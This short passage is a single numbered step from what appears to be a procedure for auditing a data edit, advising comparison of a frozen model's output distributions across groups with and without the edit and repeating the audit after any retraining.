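8. If the only reader is a frozen model, compare the distributions of its outputs across the groups, with and without the edit. Repeat the full procedure if anyone retrains the model or trains another one on the edited data.
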